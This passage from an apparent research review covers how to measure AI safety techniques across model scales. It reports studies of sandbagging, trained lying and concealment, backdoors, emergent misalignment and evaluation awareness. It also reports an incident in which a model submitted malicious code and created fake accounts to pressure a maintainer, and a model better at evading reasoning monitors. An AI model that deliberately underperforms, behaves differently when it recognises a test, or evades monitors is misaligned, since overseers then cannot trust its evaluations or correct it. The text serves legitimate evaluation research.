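If each column were a larger model than the last, the top row would show steady progress and the bottom row would show almost none, then a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this pattern in benchmarks that count only scores above some threshold, and recommends using a continuous score before claiming emergence. The same applies to tests of misconduct. If a test counts a cyberattack only when the model completes every step, a small model that completes six steps out of ten scores zero, the same as one that refuses. Counting the steps would show the behaviour developing before a model can complete the attack.

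Better metrics do not remove every jump, however. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, on two sets of exam questions, both accuracy and the probability the model gave to the correct answer improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all. That seems right, so a continuous measure is worth having but does not make extrapolation safe.

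Chance in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the results often fell into two clusters, success and failure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same pattern and adds that the chance of success rises with size. Suppose that 20% of training runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next. With one run per size, a researcher has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of seeing complete failure at the smaller size and complete success at the larger one, even though the probability of success rose gradually.

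Several runs per size would reveal this, but few safety researchers can afford to repeat pretraining. They can usually repeat only the fine-tuning that applies the technique. That captures some of the variation, but every run at a given size starts from the same pretrained model.

### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

Averaging over prompts can hide a trend, just as averaging over models can. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam. Average performance stayed flat over a wide range of training compute and then rose sharply.

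They split the questions into ten groups by difficulty and scored each answer by −(p − 1)², where p is the probability the model gave to the correct choice, so a perfect score is zero. As models got larger, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, fell and then rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out in the average until the second rise on easy questions began, which was at about the point where the average started to rise sharply.

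One of the hard questions asks where heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models assigned a probability of only 18% to the correct choice and 29% to a choice that would be correct without the "doesn't". This is the same distractor problem found in the Prize, but in an ordinary exam.

Wu and Lo then tried to predict the jump using only models below it. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, and averaged the two. This predicted the jump on MMLU better than a standard S-shaped curve did. But they located the jump by eye and chose the shapes of their curves after seeing the trends, so it was not a blind forecast. They also sorted the questions by how well the smaller models had done on them, which can exaggerate the differences between groups for those models. They found the pattern in six multiple-choice tasks and do not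 claim it is universal.

An average effect that stays flat as models grow is therefore poor evidence that nothing is changing. In a safety study, the equivalent of difficulty is how strongly a prompt provokes the fault. If a technique becomes more effective with size on mild prompts but less effective on strong ones, its average effect might not change, and the researcher would see the problem only by plotting the two kinds of prompt separately.

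### A fault that small models may barely show

Emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow narrow training, shows what can happen when a study covers only small models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o and of 12 open models, one on code with security flaws and one on code without them. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal, and an AI judge scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The difference in scores between the two versions measures the harm done by the insecure code, apart from any harm done by fine-tuning in general.

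The difference grew with model size across the 13 models (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). Among the open models, only Qwen3-235B and the 671B DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned with both random seeds tested. GPT-4o, which one outside estimate puts at 200B, did too. Three other models, of 30B, 70B and 671B, became misaligned with only one seed.

An earlier study by Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested models from 1B to 32B. It found a correlation of 0.63 in the opposite direction, with larger models less misaligned, but the result was not significant (p = 0.07). Schreiber and Goldstein point out that misalignment was rare throughout that range, so there was little variation for a trend to describe. Both results may hold for the models tested, but neither would be a good basis for predicting results in the other study's range.

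The 200B figure is not a firm threshold. The correlation depends mostly on the few largest models, and size accounts for less than half of the variation (r² = 0.45). Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If Schreiber and Goldstein had counted only those parameters, both models would rank below the 70B Llama.

The training data matter at least as much as model size. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became misaligned, although the larger ones were still worse (r = 0.90). Africa and Mani also caused misalignment in models of 7B to 70B parameters by training them on risky financial advice.

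Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping fine-tuning early, after the model has learned to write insecure code but before the misconduct spreads. The misconduct spread in seven combinations of model and seed. In five of them, early stopping prevented the spread completely while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned about the task. Only one of the seven involved a model smaller than 70B. A laboratory that could test only 8B models would have had no spread to prevent, and might have reported that early stopping had no effect.

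If small models hardly show a fault, researchers can test larger ones. They can instead look for training data or prompts that bring the fault out in small models, but they may then be studying a somewhat different fault.

### Why the cost of safety can rise faster than small models suggest

Another way to study scale is to ask how much work it takes to make a model safe enough, and how that work grows. Canale defines the effort B as the amount of some resource, such as training examples or compute, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The target might be at most 10% false answers. For each type of risk, he proposes a power law:

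B = a × N^α

N is the model's size or capability, and a and α are constants for that risk and method. If α is 1, doubling N doubles the effort needed. A developer whose safety budget grows in proportion to N can keep up if α is below 1, but eventually falls behind if α is above 1.

Real faults are often mixtures. Jailbreaks, for instance, include many separate tricks, and the effort to fix each may grow at its own rate. The total is then a sum of power laws:

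B = a₁N^α₁ + a₂N^α₂ + …

The local exponent is the slope of this curve at one size when both axes are logarithmic. Canale proves that it can only rise with size if every term is positive:

1. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be each term's share of the total effort at size N. The local exponent is the average of the separate exponents with these shares as weights: w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ + …
2. As N grows, terms with an above-average exponent gain share and the others lose it. The rate of change of each share, per unit of ln N, is its w × (its α − the local exponent).
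3. The local exponent therefore changes at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the separate exponents. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all the exponents are the same.

A straight line fitted to small models will then underestimate the effort for every larger one. In an invented example, two faults have exponents of 0.5 and 1.5, and the one with the higher exponent accounts for only 1% of the effort at the smallest size:

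B = 0.99 N^0.5 + 0.01 N^1.5

N is a model's size divided by the size of the smallest model. The forecast in the table extends the line through the results at N = 1 and N = 10.

| N | Local exponent | Actual effort | Forecast | Effort relative to size (B/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 1.0 | – | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 3.4 | – | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 19.9 | 11.9 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 348 | 41 | 0.35 |
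| 10,000 | 1.49 | 10,099 | 141 | 1.01 |

The forecast is too low by a factor of 1.7 at N = 100 and of about 70 at N = 10,000. In a study covering N = 1 to 100, effort relative to size would fall by four-fifths. The researcher would have no sign that this whole gain disappears by N = 10,000, unless they noticed that the local exponent had already risen from 0.51 to 1.00.

The proof holds only for sums of positive power laws. If one of the faults levels off or disappears in larger models, a line through the results for small models can overestimate the effort instead. The proof also covers only the effort needed to reach a target. An effect in percentage points can change sign and can't exceed 100, so it doesn't follow such a curve.

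### What the first measurements show

Canale has made some early measurements of these exponents and preregistered the main analyses. One study reuses Howe and colleagues' data on adversarial training of Pythia models. In the other, he trained Qwen2.5 models by adding a small set of adjustable parameters to each. The exponents below use computing power as the measure of effort, and the intervals are adjusted for multiple comparisons within each study.

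| Fault to correct | Models | Exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter fooled by attacks | Pythia, 7.6M–2.6B | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| False answers | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky stated aims, such as seeking power | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–72B | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |
| Backdoor with a known trigger | Qwen2.5, 0.5B–14B | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 |

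For the first three faults, effort grew more slowly than model size. The results for sycophancy and the backdoor are too uncertain to tell whether the same is true of them. A backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know has no exponent, because safety training on up to 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes.

A fault can become more common in larger models without becoming harder to correct. Before any correction, the smallest Qwen2.5 model agreed with the user's stated view in 61% of its answers, and the largest did so in 96%. Yet correcting the largest model generally took no more examples than correcting the smaller ones.

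The low exponents are weaker evidence about larger models than they seem. When Canale left out the models below 3B, the exponent for risky aims rose from 0.48 to 0.71. In his curved fits, the local exponent at 72B was close to 1 for both risky aims and false answers, though the intervals were wide. So the advantage of size comes mostly from the small end of the range and may be gone at the top.

The result for false answers also depends on the target. Larger models gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they needed a smaller reduction to reach 10%. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 (for the 10% target, measured in the same simplified way) to 0.57. In the spam study, the smaller models went through more rounds of training than the larger ones, which may have overstated how much training they needed and made the exponent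 too low.

A partial replication on Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B gave similar exponents for false answers and risky aims. The exponent for risky aims depended heavily on the smallest model, rising from 0.30 to 0.85 when that model was excluded. All the Qwen tests except the backdoor test offered a choice between two answers, so some of the training may have taught the models the format more than the behaviour. Canale makes no claim about the strongest current models, and these results don't support one.

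### How far apart, and how many

A wide range matters more than a large number of sizes. Canale gives a formula for the uncertainty of an exponent when the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale:

half-width of the 95% interval = t × σ / √S, where S = (R × ln 10)² × m(m + 1) / [12(m − 1)]

Here m is the number of sizes, R is the range in powers of ten, σ is the scatter of the results around the line (in natural logarithms), and t is the usual multiplier for small samples. It gives the following half-widths:

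| | Tenfold range | Hundredfold range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 sizes | 7.80σ | 3.90σ |
| 5 sizes | 1.75σ | 0.87σ |
| 7 sizes | 1.27σ | 0.63σ |

Widening the range of sizes from tenfold to hundredfold halves the interval around the exponent, while testing seven sizes instead of five narrows it by a little over a quarter. Three sizes are nearly useless for estimating the exponent because they leave almost no information about the scatter. If the scatter is 0.59, as in the spam study, even five sizes over a hundredfold range give the exponent only to within about ±0.5.

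*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) also recommends testing a few widely spaced sizes rather than many close together. To compare two model designs, the researchers fitted the curve at 4M and 34M parameters and checked it at 134M. Three sizes were enough because they trained at least 128 models at each and were studying pretraining loss, which follows a well-known curve. A safety researcher who doesn't know the curve's shape in advance needs more sizes, since three points can't distinguish a real change in direction from one bad result.

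Their work also shows that poor settings for small models can easily distort a trend. Small models are much more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. At 4M parameters, about 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28% at 134M. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four or 16 settings per size, they could not see the curve, and it became accurate only with 256. However, small models take little compute to tune. They estimate that one training run at 1B uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34M.

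Even after this tuning, the forecasts were reliable only up to about ten times the largest model size in the fit. Beyond that, small errors grew quickly, and curves fitted to different samples of the same experiments diverged. The results of a safety technique are much less regular than pretraining loss, so a factor of ten is the most one might hope to extrapolate.

The largest size needs repeated runs as much as the others do, though it's the most tempting place to save money. Canale's registered plan had three seeds at most sizes and only one at 72B. That single run needed far more examples to correct sycophancy than the 32B model had, which suggested that correction was becoming much harder. He then ran two more seeds, and both needed about as few examples as the 14B and 32B models. Stopping at one seed would have produced a false alarm, and it could just as easily have produced false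 reassurance.

### A rule for choosing sizes

1. Measure the fault without the technique at every available size. Start the range at the smallest model that clearly shows the fault and can do the task. A 70M model, for example, can't be sycophantic in any meaningful sense.
2. End the range at the size that the developer will deploy, or as close to it as the budget allows.
3. Within one model family, choose at least five sizes over a hundredfold range, each about three times as large as the last. Qwen2.5 comes close with 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 32B and 72B. If the fault appears only in very large models, a hundredfold range won't be possible, and the study can describe only the sizes it has.
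4. Tune the technique separately at each size, and run at least three seeds at each, including the largest.
5. Before running the largest size, write down what the smaller ones predict for it. A wrong prediction is a strong sign that the trend should not be extended any further.
6. Report the change between the two largest sizes next to the overall trend, and show mild and strong prompts separately.

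Equal steps in size are not always equal steps in capability, so the models may still need regrouping by a capability score.

If that prediction was right, a researcher can reasonably forecast the effect for an untested model two or three times larger than the largest one tested, provided that the result is labeled a forecast and comes with an interval. If the prediction was wrong, or nobody made one, the researcher can say only that the effect at larger sizes is unknown, including its direction. The same is true for models more than ten times larger than the largest one tested, even if the prediction was right.

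A fair summary of such a study might be: "The technique reduced the fault at all five sizes from 0.5B to 72B, but the reduction was 11 points at 32B and only 6 at 72B. We have not tested larger models." A developer with a 700B model would learn that the benefit may be shrinking as models get larger, and that the technique needs testing at 700B before anyone relies on it.

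## Checking that the test means the same in stronger models

Even a well-chosen range of model sizes gives a misleading trend if the test measures different things in weak and strong models. As models improve, they complete more test tasks, and some may deliberately underperform or detect that they are being tested. Each of these changes can shift a safety score even if the model behaves just as safely in use as before.

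### Competence mistaken for safety

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) separated competence from caution in models that plan a robot's actions. In one of their tasks, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving it on the table and shutting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe. The model gets a description of the scene and the available actions, but has to work out the danger itself. A program then checks each plan against fixed rules.

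They scored 23 models on 1,044 difficult tasks, using three rates:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of plans that achieve the goal.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share that avoid the danger, whether or not the plan would work. If the model forgets a step, such as opening the drawer, the program fills the gap and checks whether the rest of the plan causes harm.
- Safety (S) is the share that achieve the goal without causing harm.

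Across the 23 models, the third rate is close to the product of the other two:

S ≈ F × SI

The 18 open models range from 3B to 671B parameters. Their feasibility ranges from 0.4% to 99.3%, but their safety intention only from 37.6% to 56.9%. For each tenfold increase in size, feasibility rises by 26.8 percentage points, safety by 12.0 and safety intention by 4.5. Larger models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work.

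The same thing can make a technique look good. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took the test both with and without step-by-step reasoning:

| | Feasibility | Safety intention | Product | Measured safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 51.4% | 46.4% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| With reasoning | 99.3% | 56.9% | 56.5% | 56.3% |

Reasoning raised the safety rate by about 37 points. But if only safety intention had improved and feasibility had stayed at 51.4%, the product of the two would have risen by about 5 points.

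The product is too high for most models of moderate ability. For Qwen3-Coder-480B it gives 25.1%, but the measured rate is 16.8%. The formula would be exact if working plans and failed plans avoided danger equally often. The published figures imply that this model's working plans avoided danger 32% of the time and its failed plans 65%. A failed plan may leave out the dangerous step along with the useful ones, so safety intention probably still overstates the caution of models that plan badly. Caution may therefore grow somewhat faster than 4.5 points per tenfold increase in size.

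The choice of outcome can even determine whether a technique seems to help or harm. Suppose extra training raises feasibility from 50% to 80% and leaves safety intention at 50%. Safe and dangerous completions both rise from 25% to 40% of tasks, so a researcher would report a 15-point benefit by counting the safe ones or a 15-point harm by counting the dangerous ones.

Counting harm makes weak models look safe. Llama 3.2 3B produced working but dangerous plans in about 0.5% of tasks, compared with 43% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with reasoning. The smaller model did little harm because it could hardly plan, even though its safety intention was lower (41.4% against 56.9%).

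Some widely used safety tests have the same weakness. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, and 100 of them ask for copyrighted text. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result on these items depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. A small model that never memorised a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, and a judge may score that failure as safe behaviour.

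A study can guard against both mistakes by reporting competence and caution separately for every model, with and without the technique. Few tests can fill in missing steps as the robot benchmark does. A simpler method is to count attempted harm as well as completed harm, and to use harmless tasks to check whether the model has the skills that the harm requires.

### What researchers have shown about sandbagging

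Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Most experiments on it use tests of ability, because the main worry is that a model will hide a dangerous skill. Sandbagging could mislead a study of a safety technique in two ways. If the technique is meant to remove a dangerous skill, it will appear to have worked when the model is merely hiding the skill. And a strong model that underperforms on the capability test will be grouped with weaker models.

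The evidence differs according to what makes the model underperform. In the simplest experiments, the prompt tells it to. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) gave this instruction to three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Only Llama 3 8B clearly complied, and its accuracy on a ten-option exam fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. Its method was crude. It chose option E about half the time, and its accuracy rose to 72% when E was the right answer. Cacioli warns that a more capable model might choose wrong answers based on their content, which would leave no such pattern.

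Other researchers train a model to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. They can then use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability. This sandbagging doesn't depend on an instruction in the prompt, but it is still a fault that the researchers introduced deliberately.

There is less evidence of models underperforming when nobody has told or trained them to. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, adapted an earlier experiment in which several leading models had done so. They asked Mistral Large to do its best on a set of maths questions, but the files it read included a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it scored too well. The model scored lower than it did when the note said poor scores would be penalised. The researchers did not tell the model to fail, but they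 gave it a reason to, so the result does not measure how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

### How well detection works

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, describes a test of whether deliberate underperformance can be detected under realistic conditions. One team prepared five models, two of them trained to underperform, and another team had to find those two without knowing how any of the models were trained. The second team first read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. It judged only one of the five models correctly and suspected all three harmless ones. After it was allowed to train the models, it judged two correctly.

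Probes did better than reading transcripts. Their scores were raised for one of the two sandbagging models on many tests, but they also gave false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to act on the results.

Training on a single correct answer from the test worked best. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the contest. Some harmless models also improved, so removing sandbagging was easier than proving it had occurred.

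After the contest, Taylor and colleagues also tried Tice and colleagues' method of adding random noise to a model's parameters. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but it can raise a sandbagging model's score by disrupting whatever holds the model back. The improvement ratio is the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. It averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on the others (p = 0.018). A model that scores 50% without noise would reach about 55% at the first ratio and 52% at the second. Individual results varied widely (±0.116 and ±0.076), so the method could not reliably identify a sandbagged task.

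### Whether detectors work equally well at every size

Tice and colleagues had found much higher ratios in models that a prompt told to underperform, and their results allow a rough comparison across sizes:

| | School science | Hazardous knowledge | General exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 1.39 | 1.76 | 1.27 |
| Phi-3 small (7B) | 1.54 | 1.20 | 1.51 |
| Phi-3 medium (14B) | 10.29 | 2.58 | 2.25 |
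| Llama 3 8B | 1.97 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.74 | 2.04 | 1.56 |

Without the instruction to underperform, none of these ratios exceeded 1.08. The largest model in each family has the highest ratio on all three tests, so detection seems to get easier with size. However, the ratio also depends on how fully a model obeyed the instruction. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.29 means Phi-3 medium scored below 10% before the noise, far worse than guessing. Larger models may have higher ratios only because they were better at following the instruction to underperform. Each 70B figure is also a single measurement.

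The broadest comparison concerns lying, which is related to sandbagging but not the same. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models, from 2B to about 1,000B parameters, using prompts that told the models to lie about facts they knew. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Two other papers found a similar trend with model size. In *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and Socha, 2025), probes did no better than chance on 1.5B models but were right 70 to 80% of the time on models above 7B. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), probes for false statements and sabotage improved with the size of the underlying model.

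Most of the detectors did worse on trained lies than on prompted ones. Cooney and colleagues also trained 27B models to conceal particular behaviours, including one that underperformed on maths questions in English. Three of the detectors had been right 81 to 85% of the time on prompted lies, but were right only 50 to 65% of the time on these models, where guessing gives 50%. The fourth, an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning, reached 82%, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour.

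None of these studies compares detectors of trained or uninstructed sandbagging across model sizes. The comparison for prompted lying is good enough to show a problem for any study that measures its outcome with a detector. Suppose a technique halves lying from 20% to 10% in both a weak and a strong model. If the detector catches 50% of the weak model's lies and 90% of the strong model's, the measured effects are −5 and −9 percentage points. The technique would seem to work nearly twice as well on the strong model, although it works equally well on both. A researcher can correct for this only by measuring the detector's accuracy at each level of capability.

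### How evaluation awareness can create a false benefit

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. For a safety technique, what matters is whether the effect differs between prompts that the model recognises as a test and prompts that it doesn't. If w is the share it recognises, then:

effect in the test = w × (effect on recognised prompts) + (1 − w) × (effect on unrecognised prompts)

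In an invented example, three models misbehave on 30% of prompts without the technique, whether or not they recognise the test. The technique teaches them to behave well only when they recognise a test. Their rate of misbehaviour then drops to 5% on tests they recognise but stays at 30% in real use.

| | Test prompts recognised | Rate with the technique | Effect in the test (points) | Effect in use (points) |
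|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 27.5% | −2.5 | 0 |
| Medium model | 40% | 20% | −10 | 0 |
| Strong model | 80% | 10% | −20 | 0 |

The study would report that the technique becomes more effective as models improve, even though it doesn't help users of any of them. The researchers would also be most confident in the result for the strong model, where the test is least informative.

Test awareness can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the strong model already behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and the technique halves its bad behaviour elsewhere, from 30% to 15%. If it recognises 80% of the prompts as tests, the measured rate falls only from 6% to 3%, so a 15-point benefit looks like a 3-point one.

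Researchers disagree about whether awareness of being tested generally grows with model size, but recent models show more of it. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and published the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate could therefore reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both.

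The replay also showed that a model's stated beliefs are a poor guide to its actions. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A safety test that only asks a model what it would do may therefore miss harmful actions.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. The system card, which describes OpenAI's safety testing, adds that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The improvement may well be real, but these results can't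 separate it from the rise in awareness. Researchers who look for awareness in a model's written reasoning will probably also miss some of it.

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It uses a table of who passed which questions to estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. In a safety test, the test-takers are models, the questions (called items) are prompts, and a model usually passes an item by responding safely. The standard formula is:

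P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the model passes the item, θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If θ equals b, the model passes half the time. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply the item separates models just below that point from models just above it. With b = 1 and a = 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 pass 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. With a = 0.5, they pass 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, so the item is much less useful for telling them apart. "Ability" here means only a tendency to pass this kind of item, and is separate from general capability.

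Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the formula to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for common factors behind the eight results. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

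These factors matter for anyone who averages several safety benchmarks. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). A technique that makes a model refuse everything would raise its scores for refusing harmful requests but lower its OR-Bench-Hard score. If a study averages four tests of refusal with one of excessive refusal, such a technique will look like progress. Reporting the effect on each factor separately avoids this problem.

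The formula can also reveal an unusual pattern of answers behind an ordinary total score. Suppose a model's estimated ability gives it a 90% chance of passing an easy item, 50% for a medium one and 10% for a hard one. The chance that it passes the first two and fails the third is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 40.5%. The chance that it fails the easy one and passes the other two is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5%. Both patterns score two out of three, but the first is 81 times as likely. Person-fit statistics measure how well a pattern of answers matches the formula's predictions.

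To test this check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were in an evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. This is a prompted imitation of a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. They set the threshold so that 10% of ordinary models would also trigger it:

| | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Extra caution only in the model's weakest category of harm | 90% |
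| Extra caution only when a trigger phrase appears | 97% |
| Extra caution on every item | 35% |

A model that is more cautious on every item looks like a safer model, so its pattern of answers does not seem unusual. Comparing its ability with an earlier estimate flagged 84% of these cases, and combining this comparison with the check on answer patterns caught 94 to 97% in all three conditions. The earlier estimate must come from a time when the model behaved normally, and no such estimate exists if the model has recognised every test since its release.

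Person-fit can therefore show that a total score is suspect, but not why, and a clean result does not prove that the model behaves the same way in use. All the cases in this experiment were prompted, so they are probably easier to catch than ones that arise in training. Before using the check to compare capability levels, a researcher should also confirm that it flags about the same share of ordinary weak and strong models.

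### Items that behave differently in strong and weak models

An item may also be unsuitable for comparing two groups of models, a problem psychologists call differential item functioning. Researchers check for it by comparing models from the two groups that have the same estimated ability on the whole test. If one group still passes the item more often, the item also measures something other than that ability.

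Stewart and colleagues ran this test on HarmBench results for 81 models. They sorted the models into three bands by how well they refused harmful requests, then compared the pass rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within each band. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no real group differences. Of the 398 usable items, 13 showed a difference above the limit set by these simulations. When they matched models on separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and copyright requests, only one item did. Mixing three kinds of item in one score may therefore have produced much of the apparent difference between developers, though matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences.

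They did not compare capability levels, but the same steps would work:

1. Use responses from before the technique, so that its effect can't be mistaken for a faulty item.
2. Split the models into weak and strong by a general capability score that doesn't include the safety test.
3. Within each kind of item, match weak and strong models on their ability to refuse.
4. Compare their pass rates on each item, and find the chance limit by simulation.
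5. Read the items that exceed it, and estimate the technique's effect with and without them.

An item that asks for a complicated piece of malicious code might fail this check. Weak models could pass the item more often than strong models with the same general tendency to refuse, because the weak models' code doesn't work and the judge scores it as harmless. If the technique's effect changes greatly when such items are left out, the original result depended on items that measure different things in weak and strong models.

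The method needs enough weak and strong models with overlapping refusal rates. Stewart and colleagues had only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, many with shared training, and regard even these comparisons as uncertain. A study of five models can't use the method with its own data alone, but it could use the item results from a larger public dataset.

The method also misses any change that affects all items equally. If strong models recognise the whole test and pass every item more often, the formula gives them a higher ability estimate and no single item stands out. Finding no faulty items therefore does not rule out evaluation awareness.

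### Varied realism

The most direct way to look for test awareness is to run the same test in several versions, from obviously artificial to as realistic as possible, and estimate the technique's effect in each. In the invented example, the strong model recognised 80% of prompts and the effect was −20 points. If a more realistic version cut recognition to 20%, the effect would shrink to −5. If the technique worked equally well on recognised and unrecognised prompts, the effect would stay the same. The comparison has to include every capability level, because the same change in wording may keep a weak model from recognising the test but not a strong one.

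Making a test more realistic can change the results even if the models never recognised the original as a test. Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of their robot tasks, which made the tasks more like a real household. Safety intention fell by 10.9 points on average across seven models. GPT-5-mini still planned almost perfectly, but its safety intention fell by 24.4 points. The extra actions most likely distracted the models from the danger. If an effect shrinks in a more realistic version, that is a good reason to distrust the simpler test, but it doesn't prove that the models recognised it as a test.

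An effect that stays the same across more and less realistic versions of a test doesn't prove that the models failed to recognise the test. A strong model may recognise even the most realistic version, and then every version produces the same wrong result. The best protection against this is to check records of real use, where a developer can examine them.

### Capability elicitation

Capability elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance out of it, through better prompts or a little training. It is most useful for testing techniques meant to remove a dangerous skill. Suppose a technique lowers a model's score on a test of that skill from 70% to 30%, but training on one correct answer brings it back to 68%. The technique has hidden the skill without removing it. A researcher should run this check at every capability level, since the technique may remove the skill from a weak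 model and only hide it in a strong one.

The experience of Taylor and colleagues suggests some rules for doing this:

- Train on an example from the test in question. Training on other tasks did almost nothing for the model that underperformed on only one.
- Keep the training example out of the final test, and check that it doesn't give away the other answers. Almost every model learned to win at noughts and crosses from one example, because the opponent always played the same moves.
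- Apply the same training to models of similar capability that have no reason to underperform. One harmless model gained 10 points on difficult science questions.
- Don't treat the whole gain as hidden ability. One sandbagging model improved by about 35 points with training, but only 13 with its password.

A large gain shows that a model could do more than its first score suggested, but not that it was holding back on purpose. A small gain is reassuring only if the same method has recovered hidden skills in comparable models. So far, the method has mainly worked in models with deliberately planted faults, and skills hidden that way may be easier to recover than skills hidden by faults that arise on their own.

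Elicitation is much less useful for measuring conduct than for measuring capability. Training a model on a good answer to a safety question teaches it to behave well on that question, so the test no longer shows how it would have behaved without the training. Elicitation can help only by showing whether a weak model that did no harm was capable of doing any.

If a check fails at one capability level, the study should report the effect there as unmeasured and keep the estimates for the other levels. Dropping the affected models without saying so would mislead readers, because those models will often be the strongest, and an average over the weaker ones would appear to cover the whole range.

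## Choosing the capability measure and the groups

A researcher who wants to report a technique's effect at each level of capability must choose a capability measure and decide which models to group together. Either choice can change the direction of a trend, because models that differ in capability usually also differ in developer, training recipe and release date.

### Four measures of capability

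| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Size | Training data, length of training, later training |
| Training compute | Size and amount of training data together | Quality of the data, efficiency of the methods, later training |
| First principal component of benchmark scores | General performance, however the developer achieved it | Developer, release date, safety training |
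| Published capability index | General performance, on a scale that other studies can share | Developer, release date, safety training |

Parameter counts work best as a measure of capability within one model family. They are misleading across families, and for mixture-of-experts models, such as the largest ones in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, it is unclear whether to count all parameters or only those active for each token.

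Researchers often estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this formula, an 8B model trained on 10 trillion tokens and a 40B model trained on 2 trillion each took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it doesn't reflect any gains from later training.

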